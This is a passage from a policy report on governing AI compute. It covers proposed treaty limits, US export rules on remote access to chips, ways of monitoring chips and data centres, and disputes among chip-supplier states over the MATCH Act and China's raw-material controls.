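Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their treaty yet, and it gets harder to enforce the longer governments wait. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, the treaty's upper limit, would need only 10²², its lower limit, in a little over four years. At the faster rate, this would take just over one year. The treaty would restrict research into better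 algorithms, but only once it was in force.

Scher and colleagues also designed their treaty for a world in which existing AI systems are safe to leave running, which they thought was broadly true in August 2025. If a system is dangerous merely to run, inspectors must monitor far more chips, including those in clusters of only a few. The two governments resumed talks within weeks because Mythos frightened them, but if leaders agree only after a sufficiently dangerous model exists, they may be too late for a treaty that works by controlling training.

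One compromise is for the supplier states to act first and admit others later. A practical reason, given by Scher and Thiergart, is that fewer governments have to take part in verification if export controls keep AI chips concentrated in fewer countries. They also suggest that the United States might manage without an international agreement for a while if export controls and strong protection of model weights kept frontier development within its borders. A year later, however, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

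Suppliers could start recording new chips now without China's permission, and any delay adds to the stock of unrecorded chips that inspectors would later have to find. The hard part is getting from the first stage to the second. One possible inducement is to sell China chips for monitored data centres while still withholding chipmaking tools, since a state that later broke the agreement would gain only a few years' advantage from the chips. But China may no longer want the chips enough to agree. Bessent says its companies have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they can buy under licence. Newer chips might attract more interest.

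China and the buyers would also need reason to believe that the second stage will come. The November rule sets no terms on which a country could leave the list or help write its successor. Suppliers could publish such terms, and they could open their own data centres to foreign inspectors before asking anyone else to do so. The United States would bear most of the burden of these inspections, because it has most of the data centres.

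## Can control over exports reveal and govern how chips are used?

Oversight of AI computing would have to continue for years after a chip ships, while the chip trains and runs AI systems for whoever owns or rents it. The United States has twice tried to extend its export rules beyond the sale. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set terms for almost every country but never went into operation. The remote-access rule of November 2026 aims more narrowly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy.

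### Worldwide terms that never applied

The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country but relaxed the requirement for favoured ones. According to Mondaq (2025), the top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including the other four supplier states, and exporters could ship there without applying for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally approve applications for a middle-tier country until it reached its cap, and would normally refuse applications for the most sensitive destinations.

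The rule exempted small orders, letting each buyer import up to the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. The limit was 26.9 million in *total processing performance* (TPP), the American export-control measure of a chip's computing power.

A company that wanted far more chips could apply to become a validated operator. Firms from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere except in countries under an American arms embargo. Most other firms could get approval for particular places, up to a set size. The Bureau had to allow for cases where one company owns a data centre while others guard it, own the chips, secure the software and use the computing power. Validated operators would accept limits on what they did and report to the Bureau.

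Operators with the worldwide approval also had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A cloud company with 100,000 such chips could therefore place at most 25,000 outside those countries, and at most 7,000 in India, for example. To place all 25,000, it would have to build in at least four countries. These limits would have kept most of the world's rented compute under friendly governments, regardless of how customers used it.

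Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as offering access to American chips and models in exchange for certain safety and security measures. The rule came closest to governing AI systems themselves through its controls on model weights. Exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of an unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The requirement also covered some models trained in other countries on chips made with American technology. But a developer who published the weights of an equally capable model would have needed no licence, so the rule protected secret weights but did little to limit dangerous capabilities.

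Nobody can say how well these measures would have worked, because the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That document, which contains the new rule, formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, validated data centres and control on model weights. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Bureau kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so American law still applies to those made in Taiwan, wherever they go.

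### The remote-access rule

From October 2023, American rules required a licence to ship advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. Most companies took this to cover only purchases. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an article by export-control lawyers in the National Law Review, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly because data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers.

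The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, whoever owns them, so operators in Denmark and Malaysia alike need to know who their customers are.

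Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely. A supplier must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

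The checks extend to the customer's own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers a renter from an unlisted country that trains an AI model for a Chinese company, or just provides one to it. If a Japanese software firm rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka and supplies its model to a retailer in Shanghai, the data centre's operator may need an American licence even if it has never dealt with anyone in China. The operator's contract with the software firm may give it no right to ask who uses the model.

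The rule's most important part for compute oversight concerns chips already installed. The Bureau treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer" within the country, even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same operator. Whoever has the chips then needs a licence, even if they had no part in importing them. Suppliers must warn recipients of this duty (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Data centres already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from listed countries have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and an application still pending on that day is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume".

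An exception covers systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, but companies must file information with the Bureau to use it. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. This is one of the few cases where a company's duties depend on what its chips compute, and the Bureau would have to rely largely on the company's description.

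The separate licence requirement for chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand applies regardless of how the chips will be used. National Law Review (2026) lists what suppliers must report each month to keep American-owned companies there exempt: the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The Bureau could use these reports to keep a fairly good register of new chips arriving at American-owned sites, but it would learn nothing about how the chips were used afterwards.

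The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. Under this rule alone, a Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor could rent them in Virginia without one.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The American formula for TPP takes the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions, doubles it, and multiplies the result by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

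2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

Fewer chips are needed to reach the computing power threshold if they are newer. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s exceed it, as do five of the company's 72-chip racks. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import more than twice that much computing power each year without a licence.

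Under the assumptions that Sastry and colleagues use for an H100 in training, 758 H100s together perform about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, a customer would need 51 days to reach 10²⁴ operations and about 14 years to reach 10²⁶. Customers can therefore need a licence while they are still very far from training a frontier system, although they might use the same chips to run one.

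TPP also measures only speed, regardless of how long the chips run. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays under the threshold and could perform more than 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than DeepSeek's R1 took, while a company that rents 800 for a day exceeds it and performs about 2 × 10²². A regulator worried about dangerous training runs would do better to count operations or chip-hours. The threshold makes more sense as a limit on how much computing capacity Chinese companies can use at once, but even then it may miss a customer that divides its work among unrelated operators, because it applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear whether an operator must add together the capacity it rents to separate companies from listed countries.

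### Whether the law reaches computing services

The Bureau's authority over rented chips is open to doubt. In 2009 it advised that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which the Bureau had backed to extend its powers, by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises every part of the new rule without that bill. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, the next one will have to start again.

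The Bureau tries to avoid the problem by regulating the chip instead of the service. If a new use counts as a transfer of the chip, the ordinary law on transfers applies. This approach is easier to defend when a supplier knows who will rent the chips it is about to ship, because export controls have long depended on the buyer's intended use. The case is weaker when an Indonesian company signs a new customer for chips it lawfully bought two years ago. A court that read the statute narrowly might uphold the supplier's duty but strike down the operator's. The United States would then keep its control over new chips but lose much of its new control over those already abroad.

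The Bureau also now says that its 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely, and that companies that shipped without one should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable". Many operators had relied on the older advice.

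### What a data-centre operator can see

Both rules make private companies do most of the monitoring. A cloud operator knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it bills for them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor chips or enforce limits on them, rates records of this use as usable for oversight today. The records do not cover a company that runs its own chips, and no operator can see what its customers do on another operator's machines.

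Operators can also learn something about a customer's work without reading its data or code, because training an AI system puts a distinctive load on processors, memory and network. Ansari cites classifiers that used these signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but under cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested whether the classifiers still work when customers disguise their jobs, and those are the customers regulators most want to find. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that training was taking place, not whether the system was being trained to translate text or to find weaknesses in power grids.

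Electricity meters show even less. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 758 of them need about half a megawatt, roughly 5% of the power of a modest 10-megawatt data centre. A meter at the site's boundary would not show whether a Chinese customer had crossed the American threshold. It would be more useful for finding a very large undeclared site. However, climate simulations and other scientific computing also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms.

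Checking customers' identities is technically easy for a single operator, but a customer refused by one company can try another, perhaps in a country that requires no checks. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for operators to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal limit. That would fix the problem of time in the American threshold. To catch customers who divide their work among several operators, the operators would also have to share their totals with each other or with a common authority, which the November rule does not create.

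Most of this information stays with the operator unless the Bureau or a supplier asks for it. An operator that depends on Chinese customers has a reason to ask them few questions, and a supplier in California must judge the operator's answers from a distance. Under the rule, those who provide too little information risk losing future chips, but there is no equally strong way to detect false information. Ansari makes a similar criticism of AI laws in the European Union and the United States, which have used training compute to decide who has extra duties but have relied on developers to report it themselves.

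### What a chip could prove about itself

Many proposals would move some of the checking into the chip, so that a regulator need not trust its owner.

Location checks are the closest to deployment. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be on the Chinese mainland. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because network congestion can cause delays too. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to reply from another machine.

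Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. The original versions would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that advanced chips be equipped with location verification before export. Exporters would also have had to report any sign that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

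A chip in Johor would pass every location check even if a company in Shanghai used it remotely all day. Such checks could help find smuggled chips, but they cannot enforce the remote-access rule, which depends on who uses the chip.

*Metering* would show how much computing a chip has done. An H100 already has internal counters for its operations and for the data it exchanges with other chips, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone with control of the chip's low-level software could interfere with them. Ansari considers them adequate only where operators cooperate. A sturdier design by the researcher James Petrie would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would stop essential circuits from working once a licensed allowance ran out. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most

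10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Space is therefore no obstacle. But the blocks would lie exposed across the surface of the chip, where an owner with the right equipment could try to disable them. Another design puts a separate guard processor and the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. That is easier to protect, but everything the chip sends or receives must pass through the guard, and nobody has published how much this would slow it down.

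| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Chip-hours and type of chip used | Usable now | Miss privately run chips and other operators |
| Workload classifiers | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now with cooperative operators | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Customer checks | Who rents, and who owns the renter | Near-term | Customers can divide work among operators |
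| Power meters | That a large cluster is running | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot identify AI on their own |
| Location checks | That a chip is within a certain distance | Software exists; not yet a general requirement | Do not show who uses the chip |
| On-chip metering | Number of operations performed | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

The ratings are Ansari's, except the one for location checks, which follows from Nvidia's software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If they began in January 2027, metering would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would have no meter, but by then they would be much less useful for frontier training.

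Ansari doubts that any chip can be made tamper-proof against a determined state, and recommends seals that reveal tampering, like those nuclear inspectors use. Such seals are useful only if someone can check them. Remote checks might detect some tampering, but to find the rest a person would have to enter the data centre, and the exporter's law cannot compel the other state to allow that. The better forms of on-chip monitoring therefore depend on the consent of the state where the chips are, which advocates of a treaty with China treat as the starting point.

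### Chips that go missing

The amount of smuggling is a rough test of how well suppliers can track their chips. In 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median is about 185 times the number of H100s that triggers the remote-access rule.

That estimate covers 2024 and should not be applied to 2026, because the legal trade has changed so much since. Official Nvidia exports to China paused in 2025. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for chips such as the H200 case by case, instead of normally refusing them, and buyers who can get chips legally have less reason to smuggle them. The new limits on renting could give buyers more reason to smuggle.

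The width of the range matters as much as the median, and its top is at least twenty times its bottom. Smuggling is hard to measure in any trade, but these chips are among the most expensive and closely controlled products in the world. Yet the US government, which has the strongest hold on their supply, could not say publicly, even to the nearest 100,000, how many had reached China. An estimate this rough might be enough to judge whether export controls slow China down, but it would be far too loose for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which would require declaring any group of more than 16 H100s.

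### Denying compute to rivals and checking AI systems

The suppliers' strongest power is still to refuse access to chips, and the November rule has extended that power from sales to rentals. But the United States cannot take back a chip that is already in a foreign data centre. A data centre that ignores the February deadline would "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau, and an operator with enough chips for the next few years might accept that risk. Large cloud companies probably would not, because they need new chips every year and do other business in the United States.

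The United States can now govern the use of exported chips to some extent by attaching conditions to licences. A licence can specify whom a foreign data centre may serve, and operators are likely to rewrite their contracts as a result. Similar conditions apply even to sales to China. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that applicants for the new H200 licences must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have the chips tested there by a third party, and guard against unauthorised remote access. It is less clear how well the Bureau can enforce such terms, because it still has little ability to observe how chips are used. It can ask suppliers about their customers, and it receives monthly reports on some shipments, but it cannot independently see what runs on a chip in Malaysia or France.

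The other supplier states still have little beyond the power to refuse, since the machinery of customer checks is American.

None of these rules tests whether an AI system is safe. Suppose a French company with no Chinese customers trains a model on 100,000 H100s in France, and the model turns out to be good at designing pathogens. The remote-access rule would never require a licence. But the operator would need one if a hospital group from Shanghai wanted to use 800 H100s in the same data centre to analyse tumour scans. The Bureau cites dangerous uses of AI, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, as a reason for the rule, but it judges danger by the customer's nationality. That may be a sensible shortcut for a government whose main fear is Chinese military power. It would be a poor one for an overseer who claimed to protect everyone, because companies in any country can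 cause accidents or misuse AI.

Export licences and customer checks could in principle also be used to make AI safer. A licence might require a data centre to refuse any training run above a certain size unless an independent body had tested the developer's earlier models, and customer checks could help identify who was planning such a run. The United States has not asked foreign data centres to do this, and it would have to enforce such a rule with the same incomplete records it now uses to look for Chinese customers.

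## Will the supplier states act together?

The United States wrote the remote-access rule alone, but the chips the rule covers come from Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines and Korean memory. How much the United States needs the other supplier states' help depends on the buyer. Brazil buys finished chips, nearly all of them American designs, so the United States could cut it off almost alone. China also buys machines to make its own chips, and it can order many of these machines from several countries, so the United States would need those countries to restrict sales too.

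A government that keeps selling undoes the others' refusal only if its companies offer a substitute for what the others withhold. Nikon and ASML both make immersion DUV machines, so a Dutch ban by itself would send some Chinese orders to Japan. Tokyo Electron also competes with American toolmakers. But Japanese etching machines cannot print an EUV pattern, so continued sales of equipment for one step need not undo a refusal to sell equipment for another. Other countries' equipment exports jumped after the American measures, which suggests that the effect can be large where products do compete. *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), a statement from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, calls this problem the "allied gap".

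Suppose two supplier states each earn 4 from selling a tool to China. If both refuse, each gains security that it values at 6. If only one refuses, the other takes all the orders and earns 8, and neither gains any security. These figures are invented. The table shows the results for one of the two states.

| This state's choice | The other refuses | The other sells |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 6 | 0 |
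| Sell | 8 | 4 |

Each state does better by selling, whatever the other does, so both sell and get 4, although both would get 6 if they both refused. A penalty of more than 4 for selling would make refusing the better choice, and each state might welcome it if it bound the other too. But if one government values joint refusal at only 3, it would rather both states sold, and the penalty would force it to act against its own judgement. The Netherlands fits the first case with ASML's best machines, which it has withheld from China for years, and the second with the older ones, which it resists giving up.

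### From American rules to Dutch and Japanese ones

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese factories turned to DUV machines instead and bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. American toolmakers lost business that their Dutch and Japanese competitors were free to take. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. That July, nine months after the American rules, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In September the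 Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more capable immersion lithography machines. Neither country's rules named China.

The Dutch rules left out two of ASML's older immersion lithography machines, the 1970i and 1980i. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reports that the United States restricted these on its own in October 2023, arguing that they contained some American parts. ASML then had to satisfy two licensing offices, and members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models. Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch Government* notes that the new Dutch rules adopted American wording on lithography, and that ASML expected no effect on its earnings. The change mattered mainly because Dutch officials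 would now decide on each sale instead of American ones.

A similar bargain followed in December 2024, when Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own. South Korea had no comparable controls and got no exemption. Taiwan acted under its own law in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of companies that Taiwanese exporters need a licence to supply.

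The supplier states have aligned their controls considerably, more than their commercial interests alone would explain. But the United States usually moved first, and the others joined under pressure or to regain control over their own exports.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of Congress from both parties think the remaining gaps are too wide. In April 2026 they introduced a bill in each chamber to close them. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would work in four steps:

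1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments list the tools that China and a few other states cannot make for themselves in sufficient volume and quality. The bill puts all immersion DUV machines on the list from the start.
2. American diplomats ask allies to refuse licences to export or service these tools anywhere in China, and to apply similar limits to all equipment for certain companies' factories, including those of Huawei and SMIC.
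3. After 150 days, the two departments certify whether each ally has complied. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that is taking concrete steps.
4. If an ally has not complied, diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department imposes American controls on that ally's tools.

The bill would let Washington control a Dutch machine either by claiming jurisdiction over the machine itself or by restricting how ASML uses essential American components. The *de minimis* threshold would drop from the usual 25% American content to any amount above zero. The bill also covers foreign products containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology, which includes almost any modern machine.

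Under its test for Chinese self-sufficiency, Chinese and other listed suppliers would have to meet 75% of their countries' current demand for a tool. The tool would also have to be good enough that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use it as they are to use the market leader's.

The countrywide ban would exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own, as long as they remained foreign-owned. This would protect the plants that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have there, so the burden on allies would fall mostly on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the main targets.

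The House considered a somewhat milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill as introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Servicing of machines at restricted factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusing it | Licence required |
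| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both texts let Washington lift its controls once an ally adopts equivalent ones, and require it to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its own. The Dutch government could therefore keep licensing exports itself, but its controls would have to match the American ones. The House text also forbids any extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones, which suggests that its sponsors are concerned about commercial competition as well as Chinese weapons.

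The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said that China could not make its own chips without these tools (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). The bill had still not become law by 12 November, when Mast and two other House chairmen called for adding it to the annual defence bill (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so measures attached to it have a good chance of becoming law.

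Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose consent the sponsors needed, gave it on 3 December. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that negotiators changed the text little but softened the part on servicing. The law would require ASML to get American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, but would not ban the work outright. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, so it was unclear which deadline the allies would face. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. If he signs on 31 December, a 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 28 August.

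### Why the Netherlands and its neighbours object

The Dutch government opposes the bill mainly because Washington would make the decision. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his country did not want "unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effects". The next day trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma promised parliament that he would ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it became law. On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). He planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch parliament has also written to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological advantage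 it aims to protect.

Other European governments have taken the Dutch side. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said on 30 November that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He accepted the aim of preventing misuse of dangerous technology, but denied that European controls were letting such technology through. French trade minister Nicolas Forissier said that all the EU's instruments remained available, though France would not act impulsively. These statements come from Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet with an interest in publicising Western disputes, but it took them from Reuters and Bloomberg.

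The EU could respond to the MATCH Act with its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws. Sanne van der Lugt, a trade policy researcher quoted by Xataka, notes that the EU would first have to extend the statute to cover the act and might face American retaliation. ASML would then have to choose between breaking European law and risking the loss of the American parts its machines need. The EU can make the bill diplomatically harder for the United States to pursue, but it can't quickly replace those parts.

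Money also affects whether the supplier states will act together. ASML's annual report puts China's share of its 2025 sales at 29.1%, or €9.5 billion, according to Global Times, which is less than the 33% in IO+'s account. On the lower figure, ASML's forecast for 2026 implies that its Chinese sales will fall by about €0.6 billion this year, rather than by almost €2 billion. The company therefore still has most of its Chinese business to lose. The softer servicing clause would reduce that loss only if Washington granted the licences.

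All of these governments want to restrict some sales to China. The Netherlands extended its own licensing again in 2025 and judges applications case by case. The governments disagree about the older machines and about who decides what can be sold. That leaves room for a compromise, but a deadline set by a foreign legislature makes a compromise harder to accept at home.

### Selling chips while restricting tools

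The Dutch also accuse Washington of inconsistency. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Sjoerdsma said it "doesn't add up" for the United States to allow sales of advanced AI chips to China while demanding that its allies restrict their tools, according to a Dutch news agency report relayed by Global Times.

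An American official could answer that chips soon become outdated while chipmaking machines keep producing new ones, so selling China the chips but not the machines might keep it dependent. According to IO+, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then drive ASML out of the market.

This answer is reasonable if the aim is to stay ahead of China for decades. It is less convincing if the aim is to prevent harm from AI soon, because a Chinese laboratory could train a dangerous model on H200s this year, while a new lithography machine would take years to add much to its computing power. The payment is also hard to justify on security grounds, since giving the US Treasury a quarter of the price does not make a chip safer. To a Dutch minister, the United States appears to sacrifice Dutch sales while taking a share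 of the revenue from American ones.

The charge fits the White House better than Congress. Many of the lawmakers behind the MATCH Act want to restrict chips as well. The defence package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. But Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200, so H200 sales could apparently continue. There may be few such sales. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

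For the other suppliers, the change of policy may matter more than the number of chips. A government that gives up sales at Washington's request has to trust that Washington will keep its own restrictions. The Netherlands held back its EUV machines through three American presidencies, while American policy on AI chips changed several times. A stable coalition would probably need a rule on what the United States may sell.

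### China's hold on raw materials

China has chokepoints of its own. It produces almost all the world's raw gallium, which chipmakers use in power electronics and radar. It also refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, including the ones that move parts inside chipmaking machines. Beijing has tightened its export controls on these materials since 2023, but relaxed some of them in a truce with Washington in November 2025.

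| Chinese measure | Start | After the truce |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 November 2026 |
| Export licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and for foreign goods containing Chinese ones | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 November 2026 |

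Any relief after those two dates depends on Beijing renewing the suspensions. The earlier licence requirements never lapsed, so Chinese officials could slow shipments at any time without a new law.

China's October 2025 rules imitated the American ones. They required a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Applications involving advanced chips, or the equipment to make them, would be reviewed individually. If Beijing had fully enforced the rules, a Dutch company might have needed its permission to sell to a Taiwanese factory, much as the company might need Washington's permission under the MATCH Act to sell to China.

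The pressure worked at least partly. In exchange for the suspension, the United States set aside for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. It had adopted the rule alone and also set it aside alone, with no formal say for allies who had built their own policies around American restrictions.

China can also single out one supplier. Its ban of December 2024 covered the United States but not Europe. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, China stopped exports from the company's Chinese plant. European carmakers soon ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended their intervention the following month. In the invented figures above, China can reduce what a state earns by refusing to sell, or reward it for continuing.

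If the MATCH Act passes, China may apply this pressure to the Netherlands and Japan. China's commerce ministry warned in April that it would take "necessary measures". IO+ reports that analysts expect further limits on raw materials, and that Chinese decrees issued this year threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then face punishment in China for obeying American law. A coalition can withstand this pressure only if its members share the losses, for instance through common stockpiles.

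### Agreement on anything besides China

The closest thing to a common organisation of suppliers is Pax Silica, a declaration on supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed with the United States at the start. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed early in 2026, and the Netherlands also joined that year. Taiwan took part in the first meeting as a guest. Nearly all the supplier states and some large buyers belong to the group or work with it.

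The declaration is a statement of intent, not a treaty. Its members want to cooperate on the whole chain from minerals and energy to chips and AI models, to invest together, and to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". They also promise to respond to dumping and other unfair trade practices. They do not name China, though it is plainly their main worry. The declaration contains none of the AI oversight that Belfield or Trager and colleagues propose. Members do not have to license large training runs, report how much compute they hold or let anyone inspect a data centre.

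Pax Silica goes further than denial by offering members investment and more secure supplies. The Gulf states and India might join for those reasons alone. But a promise to help one another obtain chips sets no limits on how anyone may use them, and members hoping to attract data centres have a reason to avoid discussing such limits.

The supplier states have discussed dangerous AI in other forums. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from all of them except Taiwan signed a statement saying they intended to identify thresholds at which the risks of advanced AI models would become severe without safeguards. Several of these countries have since cooperated on methods for testing models, but they did not make chip supply depend on the results, and the officials who license chipmaking tools had no role. The defence package in Congress would add location tracking for exported chips, but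 only under American law.

So far the suppliers have agreed to deny China some advanced capability and to make their own supplies more secure. They have also agreed in general terms that AI can be dangerous, without connecting that concern to their control over chips. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would require them to refuse chips to a friendly country because its regulator had failed to supervise a training run, which no supplier has promised to do. After the MATCH Act, the Dutch would probably insist on a vote before each refusal, and the United States has shown little sign that it would accept being outvoted.

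## Satellites built without American parts

Critics who warn that export controls encourage substitutes usually cite commercial satellites. In 1999 the United States began licensing these satellites as weapons. A French company then sold satellites as *ITAR-free*, meaning they contained no parts subject to the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. Later figures are now available to check whether the loss lasted.

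### How satellites became munitions again

The State Department administers ITAR, which covers everything on the Munitions List. The Commerce Department licenses commercial goods and many dual-use ones under lighter rules. Control of satellite exports has moved between the two departments several times. Satellites were still on the Munitions List in 1988, when President Reagan agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites. Congress restricted such launches after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, but presidents repeatedly waived the restriction. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department.

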